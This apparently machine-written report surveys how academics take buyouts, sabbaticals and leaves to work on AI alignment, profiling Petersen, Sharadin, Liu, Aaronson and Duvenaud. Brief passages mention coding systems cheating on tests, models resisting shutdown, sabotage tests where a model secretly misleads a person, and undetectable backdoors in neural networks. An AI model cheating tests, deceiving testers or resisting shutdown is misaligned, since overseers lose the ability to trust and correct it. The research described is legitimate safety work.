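# Residencies, sabbaticals and visiting positions for established researchers entering AI alignment

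## How academics can step away from their posts, and why alignment seeks them

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI. Established researchers from other fields can try alignment for a time without resigning. "Established" here means having a faculty or senior research post, or a comparable record. A professor's university (the home institution) may grant a sabbatical or unpaid leave, lend the professor to another employer, or accept money to cover a class. The host is the company, nonprofit or public body where the professor does alignment work.

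Alignment is technically difficult partly because developers train a system towards a target they can measure, such as passing a set of tests or pleasing human raters, and that target never matches their intentions exactly. A coding system trained to pass tests may learn to cheat on them. People can catch some of this cheating by reading the code, but that gets harder when the system works much faster than they do, on problems they only partly understand.

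### Why the field wants outsiders

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued for recruiting alignment researchers from other disciplines in a conference talk in October 2025. In the written version, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau and Irving estimate that a few thousand person-years have gone into alignment research, most of them into a handful of approaches. They argue that because so few approaches have been tried, the chance of finding a new one that changes the problem may be higher than in a mature field. Their example is theoretical computer science, where a single idea has sometimes made a hopeless problem easy. Public-key cryptography, for instance, grew from the realisation that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but hard to undo.

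That history is good evidence that one idea can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence for looking outside the field, because people already working on a problem have such ideas too, and Lau and Irving do not count how often the ideas came from newcomers. Their case is stronger where a particular discipline applies to a particular problem.

Scalable oversight is an obvious entry point for computer scientists. It is a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems on tasks too complex to check directly. In one version, debate, two systems argue against each other and a person judges. Complexity theorists have spent decades on the closely related question of what a weak verifier can learn from stronger parties it has no reason to trust. Mathematicians and physicists can contribute to the complementary work of studying the internals of trained models. Singular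 learning theory, for example, relates a model's internals to its training data, and researchers on "heuristic arguments" try to specify precisely when parts of a computation can be treated as independent.

Social scientists can contribute to alignment by studying human judgement. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI argued that aligning AI with human values requires resolving uncertainties about the psychology of rationality, emotion and bias, and it planned to hire social scientists full time to work on this. Machine-learning researchers have since worked hard to replace human feedback with automation, but they still spot-check data and outputs by hand, which Lau and Irving see as a problem for cognitive science to work on.

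Philosophers can start with the definition of alignment. Saying that an AI system should do what people want leaves open which people, on what subjects, and what counts as wanting. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill said the interesting debate lies between the extremes of a system that simply does what people ask and one whose goals are entirely its own.

Alignment is still a hard field to join. Its core concepts are fuzzy, and a mathematician used to well-posed problems could spend a good part of a year's leave looking for one. Lau and Irving therefore want people in the field to write problems down in the language of each discipline. They also want more models that are deliberately simplified, like those physicists and economists use, though they concede that training large neural networks is messy and that the models have to hold up when applied to it. They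 acknowledge a real chance that none of the lines of work they are backing will succeed. Even then, they think evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would be useful, because governments and developers could act on it.

The argument is stronger for people who have already mastered a discipline's tools, so it applies more to professors than to students, although professors also have more to leave behind.

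### What a faculty post consists of

A faculty post combines teaching, research and service (the American term for committee and administrative work) in proportions that vary. The University of Colorado's *Differentiated Annual Workloads for Faculty* (2020) gives 40% teaching, 40% research and 20% service as an example of a standard weighting, though the university uses these figures to evaluate staff and warns against reading them as an allocation of hours. Teaching has more weight under Cleveland State University's *Faculty Workload Assignment Policy* (2025), where each standard course counts as 10% of the workload and tenure-track faculty normally teach enough standard courses to reach 60%.

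Releasing an academic from a single course can free more time each week than the hours spent in class. In its *Statement on Faculty Workload with Interpretive Comments* (1969), the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) observed that teachers spend far less time in the classroom than on preparation, grading and meetings with students. It doubted that anyone teaching more than nine hours a week could keep up original research.

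Supervision is the hardest duty to set aside. The University of Kansas' *Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty Teaching Workload* lists mentoring graduate students and supervising research among teaching duties outside the classroom, so a professor released from one course would still have them. Even full leave may not remove them. Columbia SIPA's *Full-Time Faculty Leave Procedures*, which apply at the university's school of international affairs, require professors on leave to keep guiding students who are writing theses and to attend their examinations, remotely if necessary. Only protected medical leave exempts them. Existing research commitments also continue under any arrangement, because collaborators, laboratory staff and funders still expect the researcher to meet them.

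### The arrangements

Some terms for time away describe the leave a home institution grants, and others describe the position a host offers, so the same absence can have two names. For example, a mathematician on sabbatical from a university may hold a visiting position at an institute.

A course buyout is a payment to a professor's university, usually from a grant, that releases the professor from teaching a course for the term in which it runs. The university remains the employer and keeps paying the salary, and the professor's research, supervision and committee work continue. Syracuse University's *Faculty Course Buy Out Policy* sets the price at 15% of academic-year salary and benefits per course. The department chair and the dean must agree in advance, after checking that students can still finish their degrees on time, and a professor who wants to drop more than two courses in a year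 also needs the provost's approval. The money must pass through the university, so a stipend paid directly to a Syracuse professor does not buy any release from teaching.

Larger releases from teaching are close to leave. Under Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Leaves of Absence* rules, a professor can get a full or partial "exemption from teaching duties" when an outside body pays the university to free them for research. Columbia still pays the salary, and the exemption normally covers a term or a year.

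A sabbatical is periodic leave from teaching and administration, during which the professor remains employed by the home institution and receives full or partial salary from it. Columbia offers tenured professors a year at half salary or half a year at full salary after twelve terms of full-time teaching, and the University of Michigan's *Leaves, Absences, Holidays, Vacations, and University Closures* sets out much the same terms. Canadian universities can be more generous. The University of Toronto's *Research and Study Leave* sets pay for a standard twelve-month leave at 87.5% of salary. Universities also differ in how much control they keep over approving leave. At Michigan, the chair and dean must recommend the professor's plan and the president must approve it, while Toronto has agreed not to deny leave unreasonably.

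A Michigan professor on sabbatical may not work for pay at another institution or enterprise, but may accept a fellowship if the fellowship and sabbatical pay together do not exceed the professor's regular salary. An alignment fellowship from a nonprofit could fit within that rule, but a professor who wanted a salaried job at an AI company would have to ask for a different kind of leave.

Academics who take a position elsewhere usually do so on a leave of absence, which is generally unpaid, while their university holds their post open for a fixed time. The host often employs and pays them. Simon Fraser University, in Canada, has a category called remunerative leave for salaried positions with other organisations, and normally grants up to a year with one possible extension. The dean decides, on the department's recommendation. At Michigan, the president can approve a year, and anything longer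 goes to the governing board. Universities want to know that the absence is temporary. Under Kent State University's *Administrative policy regarding faculty leaves of absence without pay* (2015), a professor may take a post at another institution only as a visitor and must agree to return for the following year.

The host does not always have to pay a professor's full salary during unpaid leave. Michigan also grants "scholarly activity leaves" of up to a year for prestigious fellowships or temporary appointments elsewhere. The department may make up some or all of the difference between the award and the professor's regular salary, if the host's rules allow it.

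A secondment is the loan of an employee to another body, full-time or part-time, while the home institution remains the employer. The person works under the host's instruction and for its purposes, which is how the University of Exeter's *Secondment guidance* distinguishes a secondment from a business trip. In the University of Oxford's standard arrangement, the university, host and employee sign an agreement under which the university keeps paying the salary, invoices the host for it, and leaves the employee's pension unchanged. In exceptional cases, Oxford grants unpaid leave instead and the host employs the person directly, which is simpler for the university but may suspend the pension. The length of a secondment varies by agreement. For loans into British government, undated guidance from the UK Civil Service allows up to two years without open competition for the post.

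A visiting position is a temporary place at a host organization that lets a researcher keep their home post. The home institution normally remains the employer, and the visitor lives on a home salary, a stipend from the host, or both. A visit can last from a few weeks to a full sabbatical year. The approval a visitor needs from their university depends largely on the time of year. A professor on a nine-month contract may be free to go in the summer, while Columbia requires a request for leave for any absence of more than a week during term. A residency is a fixed-term research position at a host organization, which usually pays for it. A resident with a university post still needs the university's permission to be away.

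In a part-time affiliation, the researcher keeps working at their home institution and spends part of each week or month with the host. Each side typically pays for its own share of the time. There is no standard length, and the home institution must accept either the outside work or a smaller appointment. The rules for these arrangements are less tailored to research. Columbia can relieve professors of their duties "in full or in part" for scholarly work, but Toronto describes temporary reductions of a full-time post as being for personal reasons. Working reduced hours at Toronto can also delay a professor's next research leave or lower the pay for it.

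### Salary, career and return

Every arrangement raises three problems that someone has to deal with. The salary gap is the difference between what researchers would have earned in their home post and what the arrangement pays. Career risk is the chance that colleagues in the home field will give little credit for time spent on alignment, or count it against the researcher, when deciding on promotion, grants or jobs. The return path consists of the rules and practical conditions that let researchers return to their home post and field.

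Tenured professors have the best protection. The AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (2023) allows a university to end a tenured appointment only for adequate cause, in a severe financial crisis, or when it closes a programme or department, so a year of unsuccessful alignment work is not grounds for dismissal. Lost income may therefore be the larger worry. A Michigan professor on a full-year sabbatical loses half their salary unless a fellowship makes up the difference. The professor is also obliged to return afterwards, and one who does not must expect to repay what the university contributed.

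Untenured professors usually have to take unpaid leave, since universities such as Michigan and Columbia reserve sabbaticals for tenured faculty. A well-paying host can make up the lost salary in full, so the bigger risk is to their chances of tenure. Under the AAUP's recommended rule, a year of scholarly leave counts towards the probationary period unless both sides agree otherwise in writing. A professor who spent that year on alignment may therefore come up for tenure with fewer papers that the department knows how to judge. Some universities nevertheless encourage such absences. The University of Pittsburgh, for example, gives special consideration to junior faculty who obtain prestigious temporary appointments in government or industry.

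Scientists paid from grants depend for their salary on the work they would be leaving. Many professors at Harvard's medical and public health schools draw a substantial part of their pay from grants, mostly federal, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard's Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025). Universities call this "soft money", and Michael Lauer, a former deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, told Scientific American that scientists have come to rely on it more. US federal regulations (eCFR) require written approval before a grant's principal investigator disengages from the project for more than three months or cuts the time devoted to it by a quarter, and a year at an alignment organisation would do both.

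Such a scientist may also have little to return to if the grant ends. When funding for a full-time research officer at Columbia stops unexpectedly, the university places the officer on unpaid leave until the money resumes or the appointment runs out. An extension of up to twelve months is possible if new funding looks likely. A host that pays a generous salary for a year replaces the scientist's income but doesn't support the laboratory. Money to keep the laboratory going, or to restart it afterwards, might help more.

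The cases below start with three small grants that freed professors from teaching, followed by the leaves that Scott Aaronson, David Duvenaud and Samuel Bowman took to work at AI companies. After these are the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's leave, the new institutes for visiting faculty, a fellowship for philosophers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and secondments of professors to the British and American government institutes. The last cases are visiting places at research centres and the paid residencies at MATS and PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS). The cases differ in who employs the researcher, who pays and how much of the home post the researcher keeps. They all involve people who already have a post or a long record, and who therefore have to consider the salary gap, the career risk and how to return.

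## Course buyouts: three small grants that freed professors from teaching

A buyout changes a professor's working life less than any other arrangement. Once the university agrees to the release and the funder pays for it, the department uses the money to hire a replacement, typically a part-time lecturer on a one-term contract. The professor keeps the same salary, benefits and title because the university still counts the post as full-time.

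Universities often add a charge for "indirect costs", meaning a share of what they spend on administration and buildings. Funders differ in how much of this they will pay. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a general policy of paying universities no more than 10% on top of direct costs, so a $30,000 buyout could cost it at most $33,000.

Two of the three grants below came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small, quick grants and used donations to support work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's long-term future. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 327 payments over sixteen months, totalling $12.16 million and averaging about $37,000, with a median response time of 29 days. A quick decision helps a professor whose department has to settle its timetable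 well before term.

### Petersen's work on agency

Steve Petersen is a philosophy professor at Niagara University in New York State. In October 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $21,000 to release him from one course in each of two semesters so he could study agency for AI safety.

Petersen wanted to know what it would take for an AI system to care about its goals. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is very good at choosing winning moves but does not seem to mind whether it wins. Petersen's 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, distinguishes systems that "give a damn" about their goals from systems that merely optimise. It builds on Terrence Deacon's work on how purpose arises in physical systems. If Deacon is right that caring has to be built from the bottom up, with agents made out of smaller agents, then conventional computers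 may be unable to care about anything, however sophisticated their programs.

In the abstract of a 2025 talk at the AI&Humanity Lab in Hong Kong, *Desire homuncularism*, Petersen says that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while a system with something at stake would be more likely to fight for its goals. He adds that a system that cared might also have interests of its own, which would affect how people ought to treat it. The first claim is open to question, since an indifferent optimiser could also resist being shut down if staying on improved its score. Petersen says the main risk is that his framework never becomes a practical test for AI developers.

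Petersen's published results so far are mostly about abstraction, a topic related to agency. His CV, last updated in March 2026, lists a 2026 chapter called "Abstractions by patterns" in an MIT Press volume he co-edited. The chapter explains abstraction using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Abstraction matters to alignment because people describe what they want in simplified concepts, such as "person" or "harm", and an AI system may divide up the world differently. Petersen had already given a talk with the same title in spring 2022, before the grant, so the buyout may have helped him develop the idea but did not start it. The CV also lists several talks on agency itself, including "Agents that give a damn" at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2026, but no published paper on it yet.

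Abram Demski, an alignment researcher and collaborator of Petersen's, wrote on Manifund that Petersen was an important bridge between academic philosophy and AI safety, and that several research agendas depend on a theory of abstraction. Nearly the same wording appears in *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author calls Petersen a friend and admits they may be biased.

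Petersen did continue, and he has had some release from teaching in every academic year since 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on AI risk, first paid for an extra semester of sabbatical in 2021–22. The nonprofits Nonlinear and the Center for AI Safety, together with the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar, supported him in the year after the Long-Term Future Fund's grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then gave $12,500 for one course in autumn 2024 but nothing for the following spring, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned him down for that year. Petersen called the difference in research time between the two semesters "certainly noticeable".

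In 2025 he therefore asked for $12,000 a semester on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to individual projects. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of AI models, paid for most of one semester. Nanda was not personally excited by this kind of theoretical work, but he thought enough other people were that it deserved some resources. He also thought AI safety had more money than reasonable places to spend it. Petersen's Manifund profile lists pledges of $10,500, $1,000 and $500, which add up to the cost of one semester.

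Petersen never spent any of the pledged money. He reported that the project had found separate funding, and Manifund eventually returned the pledges to the donors. The separate funding probably came from Open Philanthropy, since Petersen's CV lists a grant from it for reduced teaching from 2025 to 2027. He had not expected that grant, because Open Philanthropy had told him it was not emphasising theoretical work without experiments.

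Petersen's case is good evidence that buyouts can sustain alignment research alongside a teaching post for years, but much weaker evidence that they bring new people into the field. He had worked on the philosophy of AI since 2005 and had been dedicated to alignment since about 2018, after he tried to refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about AI risk and found them harder to dismiss than he liked.

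### Sharadin's teaching in Hong Kong

In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $33,000 to buy out the undergraduate classes of Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, so that he could teach AI safety in a master's programme instead.

The university had just created a one-year master's degree in AI, ethics and society. The University of Hong Kong's *Programme Information* lists an elective called "AI Safety and Security", worth 6 of the degree's 60 credits. It covers how to understand an AI system's decisions, how to align powerful systems with human values, and how to keep control of systems that might seek power. Students need no background in computer science. Sharadin probably taught the course, since it closely fits the purpose of the grant and the university's *Faculty* page lists him among the teachers of electives. But the page does not match teachers to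 courses, and the university does not run every elective each year. There is no public record of how many students took the course or whether any went on to work in AI safety.

Sharadin also helped to build a local research community. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Nathaniel Sharadin* page, he created the university's first AI Impacts Workshop, which the AI&Humanity Lab's *News* announced for March 2024. The lab offered to pay for speakers' flights and accommodation, and invited papers from law, economics and computer science as well as philosophy. On the same two days it held a workshop on AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, with speakers from DeepMind and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. This may have been the same event under a new name. Nothing published connects the AI Impacts Workshop to the buyout, and Sharadin was also a fellow at the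 Center for AI Safety around that time, which may explain the workshop better than the grant does.

He has kept his post and teaches undergraduates again, and AI safety is now a small part of that teaching. He runs *CCAI9004 Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Hong Kong course on AI and human flourishing whose reading list includes work from 2026. Most of the course is about jobs, creativity and relationships, but one week covers whether AI could end human flourishing.

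The argument for funding this kind of teaching is that a professor can prepare a course once and teach it many times. The results would show up in students' later careers, where they are hard to trace to a $33,000 grant. The lack of a recorded outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the money was well spent, but it also leaves other funders with nothing to judge the idea by.

### Liu's preparation for AI safety work

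In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended the largest of the three grants, $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University. The money was for course buyouts that would let the computer scientist Anqi Liu "explore and prepare for AI safety work", and for an AI safety retreat for Liu and her PhD students. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, does not say how much was for each.

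Liu already worked on a closely related problem. Her home page describes research on "covariate shift", where the inputs to a model change (p(x)) but the relation between inputs and correct answers (p(y|x)) stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a model on scans of young patients and then use it on older patients. An ordinary model can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases. Liu's methods extrapolate cautiously and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

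Liu also works on conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones, but a 2024 paper she lists among her work argues that such guarantees exist for any data distribution.

People supervising an advanced AI system also need to know when it is working outside the conditions they tested it in, so these methods could carry over. Alignment researchers also worry that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. These methods do not cover that problem, which is different from a change in the data. A few months to read and choose a question would be useful to someone in Liu's position.

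The retreat may matter as much as the free time, because PhD students do much of the research in a computer science group. A professor who moves into a new subject alone still has to supervise theses on the old one. If some of the students also become interested in alignment, supervising them becomes part of the professor's alignment work. None of the other grants was designed to interest students in alignment.

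There is no public record of what the buyouts or the retreat led to, including whether the buyouts changed Liu's research. Her home page, where the latest news is from 2025, mentions neither of them. The recent papers listed there deal with subjects such as radiation therapy and surgical robots, but they would have been under way before the grant. Liu is clearly interested in the area. Schmidt Sciences' *Anqi Liu* page lists her as a grantee of its programme on the science of trustworthy AI, although the page is undated and the award may have come before the buyouts. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Anqi Liu* page, she says she wants to help make sure that AI brings benefit and not harm.

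### Grants for developing a course

Open Philanthropy also allowed buyouts in a programme that paid academics in any country to develop new university courses on topics including technical alignment. Professors could spend the money on a release from teaching, summer salary, graduate assistants or guest speakers. Open Philanthropy expected grants to mid-career academics that covered salary or buyouts to total roughly $30,000 to $50,000.

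The application was short. A professor sent a one-page outline, a brief reading list, a budget and a CV, and could change the course substantially afterwards as long as it stayed on the topic. Open Philanthropy hoped grantees would teach the course at least three times but did not insist on it. After teaching it, they had to send Open Philanthropy the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and half a page on how the teaching had gone. Open Philanthropy also encouraged them to put the syllabus online, but this was optional.

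Open Philanthropy's grants include $31,773 in August 2023 for Daniel Brown's course on human-AI alignment (*University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*, 2023) and an earlier $15,524 to develop a philosophy of AI course (*University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*, 2022). Open Philanthropy doesn't say in either grant description whether the money bought out any teaching.

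Designing a course is a sensible first step for a professor curious about alignment. The professor has to read widely enough to explain the field to students, and the department gets a new class in return for the one it gives up. But because the time goes into lectures and assignments, the professor is more likely to end up teaching alignment than researching it.

### Limits of a partial release

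Buyouts carry the least risk of any arrangement in this field. Professors who find that alignment does not suit them can go back to teaching the course. They have not moved house or left their students, and colleagues who think alignment is a fad have little to object to. This especially helps assistant professors like Liu, who still have to satisfy their departments.

Petersen estimated that one course off freed about six hours a week, or 90 hours over a fifteen-week semester. That is a little more than two full working weeks, fitted around classes, students and committees. It is enough time to keep a project moving, but a mathematician or biologist new to alignment could spend all of it reading. Petersen said that without the buyout he would have to do most of the work during school breaks, and that each meeting with his collaborators needed serious preparation.

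A buyout also doesn't connect a professor with other alignment researchers. Petersen met two of them, John Wentworth and Sahil, every week, and a reading group on digital minds every two weeks, but he had made those contacts himself. The Future of Life Institute paid separately for some of his trips to alignment conferences. A newcomer without such contacts might have no department colleagues who study the subject, and could spend months on a question that an experienced researcher would have advised against. Funders could inexpensively reduce this problem by adding travel money and a regular meeting with someone in the field.

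A department can also refuse a buyout because nobody else can teach a required course, or because it doesn't want temporary staff teaching its students year after year. Some limits are formal. Syracuse, for example, requires the provost's approval to buy out a third course in a year. A professor who wants to spend most of the week on alignment will usually have to ask for leave.

Funding is the other weak point, because buyouts often last only a semester or a year and the professor then has to apply again. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, and Bergal and colleagues reported that it had put about 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold. The fund has since shut down, as EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Its replacement, described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, focuses on technical AI safety and governance, and promises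 to provide fast, early-stage funding and tolerate failure. A one-course buyout for a professor new to alignment seems to fit that description.

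## Leave at an AI company: Scott Aaronson, David Duvenaud and Samuel Bowman

Leave can free most of a professor's week for alignment, while a course buyout frees a few hours. At an AI company, the professor also gets colleagues who already work on the problem and have access to the newest systems. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from 2022 to 2024. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto spent about sixteen months at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, before returning to Toronto. Samuel Bowman of New York University (NYU) went to Anthropic in 2022, expecting to be away for about a year, and still works there.

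### Aaronson's leave from Texas

Aaronson is a complexity theorist, which means he studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. He has spent most of his career on the powers and limits of quantum computers. In June 2022 he announced in a blog post, *OpenAI!*, that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety and alignment. He admitted that he didn't know what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI system to do what people want, but he wanted to find out.

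Aaronson's job began with a discussion in the comments on his blog, where readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as hypothetical and replied that money wasn't the main issue. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious.

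OpenAI's researchers then appealed to Aaronson with a theorem from his own field, he recalled that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. They offered IP = PSPACE, a result on how much a weak verifier can check by questioning a stronger party, as a model for supervising AI. But computer scientists mostly know how to verify a program when they can state mathematically what it should do, and Aaronson pointed out that nobody can yet do that for "the AI being nice to humans".

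Aaronson had known about the arguments for AI risk since about 2005 but had kept his distance because, even if the danger was real, he couldn't see what anyone should do about it. He thought researchers in any science needed either experiments or rigorous mathematics to discover their mistakes, and alignment seemed to have neither. By 2022 researchers could experiment on systems like GPT-3. Paul Christiano, a former student of his who had helped to start OpenAI's safety group, had also laid some foundations for a mathematical theory.

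Some critics complained that Aaronson had waited until AI alignment was respectable before working on it. He admitted this, but said he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists. Aaronson had tenure, and researchers without it have even more reason to wait.

The leave disrupted Aaronson's life very little. For family reasons he worked mostly from home in Texas and travelled to OpenAI's San Francisco office from time to time. He kept 30% of his time for running the university's Quantum Information Center and working with his students and postdocs, so his research group could carry on. He did give up teaching his quantum information course for the year, and wrote that the students who had been counting on it gave him more pause than anything else.

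Aaronson planned to return to full-time teaching after the year, but his leave grew to two years. Filan (2023), interviewing him in April 2023 for the alignment podcast AXRP, still introduced him as spending a year at OpenAI. By January 2024, Aaronson was telling The Texas Orator (2024) that he was on leave "for a couple of years".

### The watermark

Aaronson arrived at OpenAI without a fixed project. He hoped to find a real safety problem that theoretical computer science could help solve, with a solution OpenAI could use in its products. He had feared that no such problem existed. Within five months his main project was a way to watermark text, so that OpenAI could later prove that its model had written it. Most of the harmful uses of a language model he could think of depend on hiding the model's involvement, such as cheating on essays, flooding websites with propaganda or framing someone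 by imitating their style.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server picks one at random with those probabilities. Aaronson's watermarking scheme replaces the random pick with one that only looks random. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next one, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. If the model considers four words equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest r. To anyone without the key, each word still seems to come up a quarter of the time. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and will find that they average about 0.8 for the chosen words, compared with 0.5 in text written by a person. If the words are not equally likely, the server can pick the one with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the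 word's probability. Suppose there are two words, one with p = 0.7 and r = 0.3 and the other with p = 0.3 and r = 0.9. Their scores are about 0.18 and 0.70, so the server picks the less likely word this time. Over many such choices it picks that word 30% of the time, as it would without the watermark.

The signal builds up over a long text. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. More predictable text needs more tokens, because there are fewer likely tokens to choose from at each step. A list of the first hundred prime numbers would carry almost no watermark. The scheme survives small edits but not paraphrasing by another AI system. Small edits leave most of the signal in place because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, and changing a few words affects only some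 of those runs.

Checking a text for a watermark requires only the text and the key. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched those records. Aaronson thought that might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but it would be hard to answer questions about a text without revealing how other people had used the system.

In November 2022 Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future releases. In May 2023 his slides for a talk in Montenegro, *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), described a prototype that the company had still not deployed. A year later he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he planned to spend his last months there trying to move it towards deployment. OpenAI never deployed it, according to *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of a talk he gave in October 2025. Google DeepMind has its own version of the watermark.

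A company that watermarks its text when its competitors don't gives customers who want to hide their use of AI a reason to switch. The benefits go mainly to teachers, publishers and readers, who don't pay for the service. Aaronson's theory could show that the method worked, but it couldn't change those incentives.

When Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI, some people suspected that the company only wanted to be able to say he was working on the problem. He replied that he could not prove them wrong and that people would have to judge him by his work. The prototype is some evidence against this suspicion, since OpenAI gave an engineer's time to his idea, but he had no power to make the company use it.

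### Aaronson's other projects and his return

Aaronson also thought about how to build an off switch that an AI system could not remove. Four computer scientists, including his former colleagues Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, had shown how to hide a "backdoor" in a simple neural network. A secret input makes the network misbehave, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can feasibly find the backdoor, even by examining every number in the network. The result was discouraging for researchers who hope to make models safe by looking inside them.

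Aaronson proposed using the result for safety by having developers plant a backdoor that would shut the system down. Even a system that suspected the backdoor existed would not know how to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch. The proof covered only shallow networks, and when he gave his lecture, nobody had tested the idea on a language model.

His third project was a theory of learning in environments where a wrong step is fatal. He called it "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which players work out which squares are safe to uncover. Computer scientists already knew that playing Minesweeper optimally is extremely hard in general. As far as he knew, nobody had proved a useful bound on how often an optimal player wins. He wasn't sure the question would be useful for AI safety, but it interested him as learning theory.

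Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to Aaronson every week. Sutskever encouraged the concrete projects but said he really wanted a mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it, though he found it hard to make progress on such enormous questions. But theorists who avoid the field's vaguer questions risk solving precise problems that turn out to be peripheral.

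In May 2024 Leike resigned, soon after Sutskever. OpenAI split up the Superalignment team, which the two had led and Aaronson belonged to, and merged it into other teams. Aaronson wrote that Leike's departure came as a shock. Aaronson's own leave was due to end that summer, and he had a professorship to return to, which someone who had resigned a permanent post to join the team would not have had.

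Aaronson has kept working on alignment since. In *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, an online talk for mathematical physicists in November 2024, he argued that progress in AI safety had been almost entirely empirical and surveyed a few places where theory could help (Aaronson, 2024). In 2025 he spoke remotely at a workshop on watermarking at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (ICLR, *Scott Aaronson*, 2025). He won a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group at the University of Texas that looks for ways to apply theoretical computer science to alignment.

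The grant may be the most important result of the leave. Aaronson had called quantum computing his main intellectual love before the leave, and in 2025 he still described his alignment work as "moonlighting". But two years at OpenAI taught him enough about the field to lead others in it, and his students can now study alignment through complexity theory without leaving Austin.

### Duvenaud's return to Toronto

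Duvenaud started closer to alignment, since his field is machine learning. In a lecture notice, the University of Toronto credits him with helping to shape probabilistic deep learning. His earlier work included AI models that design molecules and neural ordinary differential equations, which treat the layers of a network as one continuous process.

Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, according to his CV. He led a team of five that designed and built evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. The team had to fulfil the commitments about the integrity of evaluations in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. The work matters because developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that could deceive its testers would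 make the results worthless.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto centre for research on technology and society, reports in *Safeguarding the future* that Duvenaud and his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse played pivotal roles in developing a set of tests for sabotage by AI systems. In one test, a person works with a model that appears to help but is secretly misleading them. The institute says both professors worked extensively with Anthropic's alignment team in addition to their academic roles.

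The university calls Duvenaud's absence an "extended sabbatical". It ran past Toronto's standard twelve months, so the extra time probably required a further agreement. According to his CV, he stopped advising the Canadian language-model company Cohere and the investment firm Radical Ventures in June 2023, the month he joined Anthropic. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so the timing may reflect a conflict of interest. He kept his role at Fable Therapeutics, a drug-discovery company he had co-founded. Professors with several outside roles might have to give some up before an AI company will take them on.

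Duvenaud's CV doesn't explain why he went to Anthropic or why he returned, but his research has clearly changed. MATS's *David Duvenaud*, a profile on the website of a programme that trains alignment researchers, says he now works mainly on "civilizational alignment", or how to keep states and institutions serving human interests after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). CIFAR's *David Duvenaud*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, gives his focus as the governance of AGI, evaluation and catastrophic risk. Neither profile describes molecules or differential equations as his current subject.

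The team Duvenaud led at Anthropic tested whether people could trust a model, and he now mostly studies whether people would keep their influence in a world full of capable models. The second question would remain even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. A university may be a better place to study it, because AI companies are among the institutions whose power is in question, and this could help explain why he went back. But AI progress in those years might have drawn him to the subject wherever he worked.

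Besides working as a professor again, Duvenaud co-directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute and is a director of the AI Safety Foundation, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*. He also sits on a Canadian government advisory group on safe and secure AI. Few people outside AI companies have run an evaluation team inside one, so his return gives Canadian officials and students someone with that experience to consult. He kept some ties to industry, and from June 2025 to March 2026 he advised Workshop Labs, which developed privately hosted models aligned to their individual users.

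### Bowman's long leave from NYU

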